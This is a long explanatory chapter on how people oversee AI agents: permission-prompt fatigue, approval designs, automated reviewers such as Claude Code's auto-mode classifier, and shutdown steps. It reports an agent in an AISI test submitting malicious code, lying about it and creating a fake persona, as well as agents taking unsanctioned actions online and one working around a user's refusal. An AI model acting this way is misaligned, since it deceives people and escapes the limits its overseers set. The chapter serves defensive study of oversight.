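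Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests were bad. It is more revealing when compared with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude presents them for approval.

The contrast suggests that people don't accept everything an agent proposes. A plan is about what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone, and they usually see it while they are thinking about the task. A command may appear in the middle of other work, in a technical form, as one of dozens that day. But users may reject a safe plan because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many harmful plans they would notice.

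### Fatigue, automation bias and lost skill

Approval fatigue grows with the number of requests. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a person may read hundreds in a row without finding a problem, and come to believe that reading makes no difference. Approving without reading saves time on every harmless request, but it lets a dangerous one through, because the person can't recognise it without reading.

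Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal despite signs that it is wrong, can affect how people respond to even the first approval prompt. In a related effect called anchoring, people are more likely to agree with a proposal if they see it before forming their own view. A manager who reads "$110 per chair, best price found" may never ask what such a chair should cost.

Even early in the session, the testers in Anthropic's study missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the misses. Automation bias, habits from the testers' ordinary work, or a failure to understand the command may explain some of the rest, but the study doesn't separate these causes. Measures that only reduce fatigue would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

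People who approve an agent's actions instead of doing the work themselves also gradually become less able to notice problems. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, and the less prepared they are to intervene when it matters most. A buyer who negotiates with suppliers every day would spot a strange price at once. After two years of approving an agent's orders, the same buyer would have a weaker sense of what things cost, and someone new to the job may never have developed one.

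### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Mitchell and Ghosh also wrote the case against fully autonomous agents discussed earlier. The new paper questions the usual alternative to full autonomy. Its thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

The argument is that the user of an agent has two jobs, getting their own work done and supervising the agent. The agent produces plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can review them, so people take shortcuts. They trust an explanation because it is fluent, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge they would need to notice what the shortcuts miss.

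Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a system did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will reward agents for writing confident, oversimplified summaries, which users will check even less carefully. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

The position paper reviews existing research and reports no experiment of its own. Its claims about attention and automation rest on decades of work, but the evidence on generative AI is newer and more limited. That evidence includes developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The paper calls the study initial evidence, and writing an essay with AI is also quite different from supervising an agent.

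Much of this research is about people who let AI do their work, and the paper infers that supervising AI does similar damage. This is plausible for a buyer who now only supervises agents, but less clear for one who also spends part of the day negotiating with suppliers. The harm may come mostly from giving up the work, in which case buyers who kept doing some of it would avoid much of the harm. A good test would follow both kinds of buyer for months and measure how many bad orders each group catches.

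One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way, which is much more demanding. They also say that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Their reply shows that adapting is harder here, but not that it is impossible. People could also adapt by checking less, which would make them more comfortable but wouldn't make them safer.

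They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and several of their own proposals are tools of this kind. But explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and no screen design can remedy a reviewer's fatigue or lack of expertise. The last objection is that alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They add to the replies discussed earlier that training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the people giving them, which is what is in doubt.

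### How software practitioners decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use software agents at work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

About 48% of the 107 people said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. One interviewee felt that reviewing everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with a task due in three hours, they would read nothing.

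About 77% of the practitioners look harder at requests to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Almost all are more willing to grant read-only access, but 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative rights over a machine. The practitioners also consider whether an action fits the task and whether they could undo it.

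This is a sensible way to use limited attention, as long as dangerous requests look dangerous. A reviewer would probably approve the request to send report.csv, because it was expected and fitted the task.

A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. Even so, 70% said they pay close attention to permission requests. That is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% catch rate, although that rate came from different people in a different situation. The answers are self-reported, and the volunteers, recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, may care about permissions more than most people do, so the patterns of attention they reported are probably more informative than the percentages.

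Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a program that learns from it may wrongly infer that the user wants such actions to run automatically. They also found that a refusal can be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. The paper recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, as a manager might distinguish "don't pay this invoice" from "don't buy from this supplier".

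### A malicious change that people stopped

In July 2026 two people did catch an agent's harmful proposal, even though the agent pressured them. The agent was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the conditions differed from ordinary use.

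In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project. Such a change takes effect only if the project's maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer was like someone answering a permission prompt, except that the agent belonged to strangers.

*AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malicious code while looking for projects to contribute to and posted a warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, and used a second account with an invented identity to back up its claim. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly, but he stood by the warning after checking his suspicion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The project's creator rejected the change "for security reasons". According to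 AISI, a member of the public who suspected the code also opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

Demir's review was easier than answering the fiftieth prompt of the day. The proposal came from an unfamiliar account, so nobody had grown used to approving its requests. He could examine the code himself instead of relying on the agent's description. He didn't have to decide within seconds, and approving the change wouldn't have helped him finish his own work. The officers who recognised the false missile alert in 1980 had far less time, but they also had evidence that didn't come from the faulty source.

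The case shows that a person can stop an agent's harmful action, but one success can't show how often people would catch such actions. The success also depended partly on luck, since Demir happened to be looking for something to add to his résumé. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's staff didn't notice until 28 July, when they got an alert from general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the test. They then ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, and plans an independent review with METR.

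### Approving plans and batches

If people find plans easier to judge than commands, an operator can ask them to approve the agent's plan. Before the purchasing agent starts, it might list the suppliers it will contact, the number of chairs and the highest price it will pay. The manager can then correct any misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

But the agent may later depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. The approval is safer if software turns the plan into limits and sends the request back to the manager when there is a new supplier or a higher price.

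The timing of approvals matters too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake can force a restart. This result and the 39% rejection rate suggest that people engage with larger decisions, but neither measures how many dangerous plans they catch.

In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then presents all of it together. A manager who sees twenty draft orders on one page might notice that three departments have each ordered the same printer, which no single approval prompt would show. The manager is also interrupted less often. But one click approves all twenty orders, and a bad one may be hard to spot among the others. The method also works only while the orders are still drafts. Mitchell and colleagues base their recommendation of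 batches on earlier research, not on a trial of their own.

### Approving consequences

Hossain and colleagues did run an experiment, on a screen that explains what an action would bring about given everything the agent has already done. Behind the screen is a program that records the agent's tool calls without relying on the agent's account of them. It also tracks where files come from. If the agent writes a file after reading several others, the program keeps the ancestry of all of them:

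ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k).

The new file's ancestry includes at least everything in its inputs' ancestry. This rule is cautious, because the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. Even a harmless table of totals has the raw invoice rows in its ancestry, so the reviewer needs to know how the agent made the file as well as what it came from.

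In the invoice example, the screen shows the user's original instruction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. Below these details is a statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer the file to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind that statement, and any missing evidence is marked as missing. The reviewer has to decide whether the action breaks the user's rule, because the screen doesn't include that judgment.

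Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each of four screens. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
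| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

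In the earlier example, an order was worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. If these rates carried over to that example, proposing the order to a reviewer would be worth 9 × 0.917 − 20 × 0.55, or about −2.8, with the short description and about +2.9 with the consequence screen. The rates might not carry over, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people may be less alert when bad requests are rare.

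The consequence screen gave no advantage in cases that depended on a link across several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the log or the screen. The summary can also be wrong. In a separate test on 120 violations, the program behind the screen identified 107, missed seven and marked six as uncertain. A reviewer who trusts the summary may be less likely to catch violations it misses, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives people deliberately false summaries.

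### Information that doesn't come from the agent

In a short opinion piece, *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, governance adviser Neely (2026) argues from the AISI incident that approvers need information from sources other than the agent. The purchasing firm could do this by showing the manager the supplier's bank details from its own records beside those the agent supplied. If the agent has the wrong account number, the manager can then see that the two numbers don't match.

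Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports this only indirectly. Adding details from a trusted record reduced unsafe approvals, but nobody in the experiment compared those details with the agent's version. More information can also mislead people. Hossain and colleagues cite a study of another design that helped people find errors in an agent's records faster but increased their false confidence.

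A second AI model can provide some independent information, and 39% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey use another tool or agent to check work. A second model is more useful the more it differs from the first. Demir got useful help from Claude, although the agent he was questioning ran on a model from the same developer. Models with a common origin may miss the same errors, so checking against the firm's bank records gives stronger evidence than asking a second model.

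An operator can also ask the approver for a judgement before showing the agent's proposal. The manager might enter a reasonable price for a chair before seeing the proposed $110. This counters anchoring directly and gives the firm a record to compare with the decision. But it slows every approval, and Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

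### Testing and resting the approvers

An operator can check whether people are still paying attention by planting known errors among the real requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that someone who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Anthropic's study planted one command per session and showed that this method can measure attention, but it didn't test whether people become more careful when they know to expect planted errors.

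To measure a manager's catch rate precisely, a firm would need many planted orders or would have to combine results from several managers. A manager who catches three of ten planted orders could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With 30 out of 100, the range is roughly 21% to 39%. The firm must also make sure that an approved fake never turns into a real payment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job.

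Under rotation, reviewers either move to other work before their attention fades or alternate between supervising an agent and doing the same task by hand, which also preserves their skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose both arrangements and enforced breaks but do not test them. If Anthropic's figures reflect a real decline during a session and rest reverses it, replacing reviewers before the fiftieth prompt might keep the catch rate near 17%, which is better than 5% but still very low. A new reviewer also has to learn what the agent has been doing.

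Mitchell and colleagues also recommend choosing an approver who does not benefit from the approval. An employee who needs forty chairs by Monday, for example, may overlook signs that the supplier is suspicious.

All these designs work only if there are few enough requests for reviewers to consider. Suppose the firm required approval for every order and every message to a seller, and these made up 5% of the 6,000 actions its agents take each hour. Reviewers needed 33.2 seconds per request with the consequence screen, so each hour's 300 requests would take 166 minutes. That would occupy three people almost full-time, and each would reach the fiftieth prompt in half an hour. If the firm required approval only for orders above $1,000, there would be ten requests a day, and one manager could spend several minutes on each.

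## Supervising many agents by exception

No firm can afford to have people check everything that 200 agents do. The purchasing agents take 6,000 actions an hour. If a person spends two minutes on each, an hour's actions take 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours, to review. The firm would need 200 full-time reviewers, one for every agent, and those people could probably do the purchasing themselves.

The alternative is to supervise by exception, which means that people review only the actions that meet some test, such as being hard to undo, and the rest go ahead without review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the firm's staff would review 48 actions an hour. This would take 96 minutes of work, so the firm would need 1.6 reviewers. The table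 assumes that a reviewer costs the firm $40 an hour.

| What people review | Actions an hour | People needed at any time | Cost an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 6,000 | 200 | $8,000 |
| Orders and messages to sellers (5%) | 300 | 10 | $400 |
| Irreversible actions, at Anthropic's rate (0.8%) | 48 | 1.6 | $64 |

1.6 people may be too few for this firm. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where an agent can do much of its work on files it can restore. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and purchasing agents write to sellers all day, so 10 people may be a better estimate.

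Software also has to identify the 48 actions before they happen, and if it misclassifies an irreversible action as reversible, nobody reviews that action. Skipping review of a reversible action is safe only if somebody notices any mistake in time to undo it. If the firm can cancel an order only within 24 hours, a wrong order that nobody notices by then becomes irreversible.

Requests don't arrive evenly, either. Suppose they arrive at random and reviews vary in length but average two minutes. Under a standard queueing model, an agent would wait an average of about three and a half minutes for a review to start if there were two reviewers. With three, it would wait less than half a minute, but each reviewer would be idle almost half the time. Covering nights and weekends takes more staff, since keeping one post filled for all 168 hours of the week requires 4.2 employees who work 40 hours each.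 Reviewing the 0.8% around the clock would take about seven employees, and reviewing everything would take 840.

At $40 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1.33. It pays for itself only if

chance that the action is dangerous × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss prevented > $1.33.

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches half of the dangerous ones, the loss from a dangerous action has to exceed about $27,000 for review to be worth its cost. If one in 100 is dangerous, a loss of $267 is enough. A firm can therefore justify reviewing small orders from a risky group, such as first orders from new suppliers, while skipping larger orders that almost never go wrong. The loss should include harm to other people, which a firm that looks only at its own accounts will leave out.

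### What users do in practice

Many users already supervise by exception. Anthropic studied 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through its public API, along with sessions in Claude Code. About 20% of the time, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with every action approved automatically. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work between a user's message and the point where the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

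That may be right, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect people discovering the automatic approval setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

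More interruptions also don't necessarily mean that people catch more dangerous actions. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the five most common reasons was explicitly about danger, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

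People supervised agents less closely on harder tasks. They appeared to have some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who approve fewer steps, may bring more of the complex tasks. Mistakes on complex tasks are probably also harder to spot.

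Claude assigned the labels for complexity, human involvement and irreversibility. Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, but they checked the labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 87% and 67% as upper bounds. A customer may also have people review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it. The 0.8% is just as uncertain. If Claude overlooked half of the irreversible actions, the true share would be 1.6%, and the purchasing firm would need 3.2 reviewers instead of 1.6.

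Agents can reduce the work of supervision by asking for help when they need it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%). In 11% of cases, it stopped to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Questions also don't protect against mistakes the agent hasn't noticed, such as misreading a price list.

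Anthropic warns against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the workload figures support it. The company suggests instead that people should be in a position to monitor agents and intervene effectively. This is harder to verify, because an inspector can count approvals but has to test a supervisor to find out whether they could intervene in time.

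### Shared planning in Magentic-UI

Kamar's lab has built an open-source research prototype that shows how people and agents might divide the work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which Kamar co-wrote, describes a lead agent that directs other agents to browse the web, write code and handle files. The lead agent can also assign steps to the user, whom it treats as another member of the team.

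The lead agent drafts a plan in plain language, first asking the user a question if the request is unclear. The user can edit any step, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. While the agents work, the user can pause them. The user can also take over the browser, for example to choose a different seat on a shuttle bus, and then hand control back. Agents that get stuck can ask the user for help, but they are instructed to do their best without it first. If the plan no longer works, the lead agent writes a new one and asks for approval again.

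Before an action runs, it is checked by what the paper calls an action guard. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user first. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the system doesn't ask. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model looks at the particular click and decides whether the user needs to see it. This is one way to pick out the exceptions, but most of the difficulty is in judging the "maybe" actions, which is left to the model.

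The agent's developer may not know which actions on a given website need approval. *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) notes that an online bank needs a different approval process from a news article. It proposes a format in which a website declares the actions it offers to agents, so that the site's own developers can define which are critical to safety. This would help with honest sites, but a dishonest seller could declare a payment harmless, so the purchasing firm would still need its own list of critical actions.

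Mozannar and colleagues tested the system in April and May 2025 on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and sometimes writing code. A second language model played the user.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | None |
| Simulated user running on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
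| Simulated user with extra information about each task | 51.9% | 10% |

The improvement is large for so few requests, but those requests explain only part of it. The simulated user also commented on the plans and, in 18% of tasks in the best arrangement, gave an answer when the agents produced none. Its extra information included a human-written plan for the task, which often contained the answer. The researchers adjusted its instructions to keep it from revealing answers, but it still did so in about 6% of tasks. A simulated user also never gets tired or takes breaks. But it could respond only when the system consulted it, while a real person can step in at any time, so Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback.

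They also watched 12 people use the system for an hour, mostly while it ran three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. Six found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, but participants did want to approve payments. Several liked leaving tasks in the background, though some had trouble working out what had happened while they were away. One noticed that the agent was taking the aquarium's prices from an unofficial website but trusted the result anyway. Better software would not have helped much there, because the participant saw the problem in time and could have corrected it.

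The study did not measure productivity or how many harmful actions people caught. Mozannar and colleagues say the main limit on running many agents at once is people's capacity to oversee them. Suppose each task at the purchasing firm takes ten actions, so its 200 agents start 600 tasks an hour. If they asked for help as often as in the best test, they would ask about 66 questions an hour. At two minutes each, answering the questions would take 2.2 people, but approving the 600 plans would take 20. Magentic-UI can save a plan and reuse it for similar tasks, such as routine orders, so the firm could ask its staff to approve only new kinds of plan.

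### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer can check every action without extra staff. Claude Code's auto mode is one of the best-documented examples. It sorts actions into three groups, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as does anything that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the user's project also run immediately, because developers can review them afterwards with version control, software that keeps earlier versions.
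3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and handovers to other agents, goes to a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass. If the first stage flags an action, the second examines the same information again and reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also released some dangerous actions that the quick stage had stopped.

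The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and malicious text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier. But the classifier may lack facts it needs. If an agent cancels an order using an order number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

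Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An employee's request to "sort out the late chairs", for example, wouldn't authorise the agent to cancel the order. The instructions also contain more than 20 default rules on what to block, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders. An organisation can add rules and exceptions, and can list the systems it trusts.

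When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. It usually finds one or asks the user for permission. If the classifier blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions, or ends the process if it is running without a user. An operator with 200 unattended agents would need an alert when this happens, or stalled orders might go unnoticed until somebody complained.

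Auto mode has spread quickly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it began as a research preview for customers on one team plan. In August 2026 it became the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and teams, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans the following week. Many people who have never written a rule for an agent will therefore have a machine approving its actions unless they change the setting.

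### How many dangerous actions it catches

In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers caught 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that auto mode allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall catch rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode misses may also be hard for people to catch. A second check by a hurried person adds very little, though one by an expert with time and independent evidence might add much more.

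The planted commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real work at Anthropic, in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate in an independent stress test of deliberately ambiguous cases. They say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures because the workload was different.

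Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode, but it is weaker than it looks. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, nobody can work out which mode had more harm overall without knowing how many sessions in each mode were flagged.

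Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test whether malicious instructions in web pages or files could take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so the result does not rule out that about 4% of similar scenarios would work. Willison (2026), an outside software developer, would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation.

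### One day of alarms

Suppose the purchasing agents take 48,000 actions in an eight-hour day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous, for an average of 4.8 a day. An automated reviewer that catches 89% of the dangerous actions would stop about 4.3 a day and miss roughly one every two days. If it also blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions, it raises 192 false alarms a day. Harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that only about one alarm in 46 is real, even though the reviewer classifies more than 99% of all actions correctly.

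How much protection this gives depends on what happens after an alarm. The table compares four arrangements. Where people decide, the assumed catch rate is 13.6% of the dangerous actions they see, the same as the testers' rate.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that go ahead each day | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 4.8 | 0 |
| People review every action | 4.1 | 1,600 |
| Automated reviewer, and its blocks stand | 0.5 | Few |
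| Automated reviewer, and a person may overrule any block | 4.2 | 6.5 |

Sending every alarm to an inattentive person loses nearly all of the benefit, because that person approves most of the actions the software had correctly blocked. This estimate is pessimistic, since someone who knows that software has flagged an action should look harder than a tester who sees it among routine prompts, and two minutes is a long time to look. But even a person who upheld 80% of the real alarms would let through about one more dangerous action each day than if every block had stayed in place.

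This is a good reason to return a block to the agent before involving a person. Each purchasing agent takes 240 actions a day and would be blocked by mistake about once, after which it can usually find another way. It would very rarely be blocked by mistake three times in a row. An agent that reaches that limit has probably kept trying to do the same forbidden thing or run into a badly written rule, and either deserves a person's attention. The firm loses some useful work this way, because an agent may give up on a good order that a person would have allowed.

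The example combines figures that don't belong together. The 89% comes from planted commands in 2026 and the 0.4% from an earlier version of auto mode used by Anthropic's own staff, while the one in 10,000 is invented. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would miss about five a day. Either way, it would miss some, so the firm still needs hard limits on what any single order can do.

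A stricter reviewer would miss fewer dangerous actions but block more harmless ones. The *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) shows this trade-off with two language models that choose an agent's permissions for each task. RoBERTa-large, the stricter one, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, given a few examples, did so in 11% but granted riskier permissions. If the operator needed fewer than 84% of tasks to run automatically, RoBERTa-large could be set to be at least as useful as Haiku with less risk. Only Haiku could go higher, reaching 86 to 90%. The better reviewer depends on how much blocked work the operator can tolerate.

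### Whether a person still has control when a machine approves

The case for saying yes is that people still choose the rules, read the records, and can stop the agents. A person controls Baum and Laux's emergency brake in this way, by setting its sensitivity. If control is the ability to prevent unwanted results, the firm in the example has more of it with the automated reviewer, which lets through 0.5 dangerous actions a day, than with 200 people, who let through 4.1. Requiring a person to click on every action would preserve the appearance of control but let more dangerous actions through.

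The case for saying no is that nobody has decided about the particular payment leaving the account. The manager may not know about it, and so may have no chance to intervene until something has already gone wrong. The reviewer's developer also makes many of the decisions. Anthropic wrote the fixed part of the classifier's instructions and can change it, and most users will never read it. In Claude Code, the agent and the classifier are both Claude models, so they may share blind spots. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, warns that as AI developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

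Both answers are partly right, because they concern control over different things. A firm that uses an automated reviewer gives up control over individual actions but keeps control over the policy, provided it knows how well the reviewer applies that policy. A manager who has never tested the reviewer is trusting it, much as a manager who approves everything is trusting the agent.

Planting dangerous requests is a better test of the reviewer than reading a random sample of approved actions, because dangerous actions are so rare. At the rates in the example, an employee who read 500 approved actions every day would come across a missed danger about once in six months, and would then have to recognise it. The firm can plant 1,000 dangerous requests without tiring the reviewer or putting anyone under surveillance, and measure a catch rate of 89% to within about two percentage points. But the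 planted requests have to resemble the dangers that purchasing agents really meet, or the firm will learn little about how well the reviewer works in ordinary use.

Some decisions should remain with a person even if the machine catches more mistakes on average. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A better average is not enough when one error could ruin the firm, and a manager may know something about a supplier that isn't in the messages the classifier reads.

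### Letting agents earn autonomy

The Singapore Consensus tries to combine these arrangements. A companion report lists ten principles for managing agents. People can't approve every step of a long task, so the principle on human oversight is that they should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Operators can mix advance approval, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. If one agent delegates to others, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight consistent along the whole chain.

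The report also quotes guidance from Singapore's government, which lists four triggers for requiring approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users have set. The purchasing firm could apply these by requiring approval for orders above $5,000, final payments, sudden jumps in the number of orders, and anything an employee has asked to see. Checking for unusual behaviour usefully supplements a test of reversibility because it can catch a hundred small orders that would each look harmless.

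Under the same principle, an operator should start by requiring many approvals and require fewer as the agents prove reliable, as a firm might with a new buyer. The rarer the feared mistake, the more evidence the operator needs. If agents complete n actions without a serious mistake, the operator can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 actions, which the purchasing agents complete in five hours. Ruling out one in a million takes 3 million actions, or about 63 eight-hour days.

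The formula assumes that mistakes occur independently and that somebody would notice each one. A fault that all 200 agents share, and that appears on one day in a hundred, would probably not show up during a five-hour trial. The record also becomes weaker evidence when the developer replaces the model, or when the firm starts using the agents to buy chemicals instead of chairs. The operator should then restore some of the approvals until the agents have built up a new record.

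## Stopping an agent and undoing its actions

Some harmful actions will get past an operator's limits and reviewers, however good they are. The operator then has to stop the agent and repair the damage. Shavit and colleagues describe the ability to turn off an agent as a crude but critical backstop.

### The steps of a shutdown

Closing the program is only one part of a shutdown. The table shows what the purchasing firm has to do after its agents misread a price list.

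| Step | What the firm does | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A clerk sees an odd total in the accounts | The log leaves out some of the orders |
| Decide | A supervisor concludes that the fault is real | Nobody on duty knows who may stop the agents |
| Halt the process | Staff close the program that runs each agent's loop | Other software takes this for a crash and restarts it |
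| Revoke credentials | The firm cancels the agents' keys to suppliers' sites and payments | A site keeps accepting a key until it expires |
| Halt the agents it started | Staff stop every agent that received part of the work | The firm has no list of them, or they run on another company's machines |
| Deal with actions under way | Staff finish or cancel half-completed orders | The records don't show how far each order got |
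| Restore what changed | Staff correct the records, return goods and recover money | A supplier refuses, or the backup contains the same error |

Closing the program prevents new actions because the model can act only through the harness, but it doesn't cancel requests the harness has already sent. A supplier that received an order will still pack the chairs, and the bank will still send a payment scheduled for five o'clock. Any agent that the purchasing agent started elsewhere has its own harness and keeps running.

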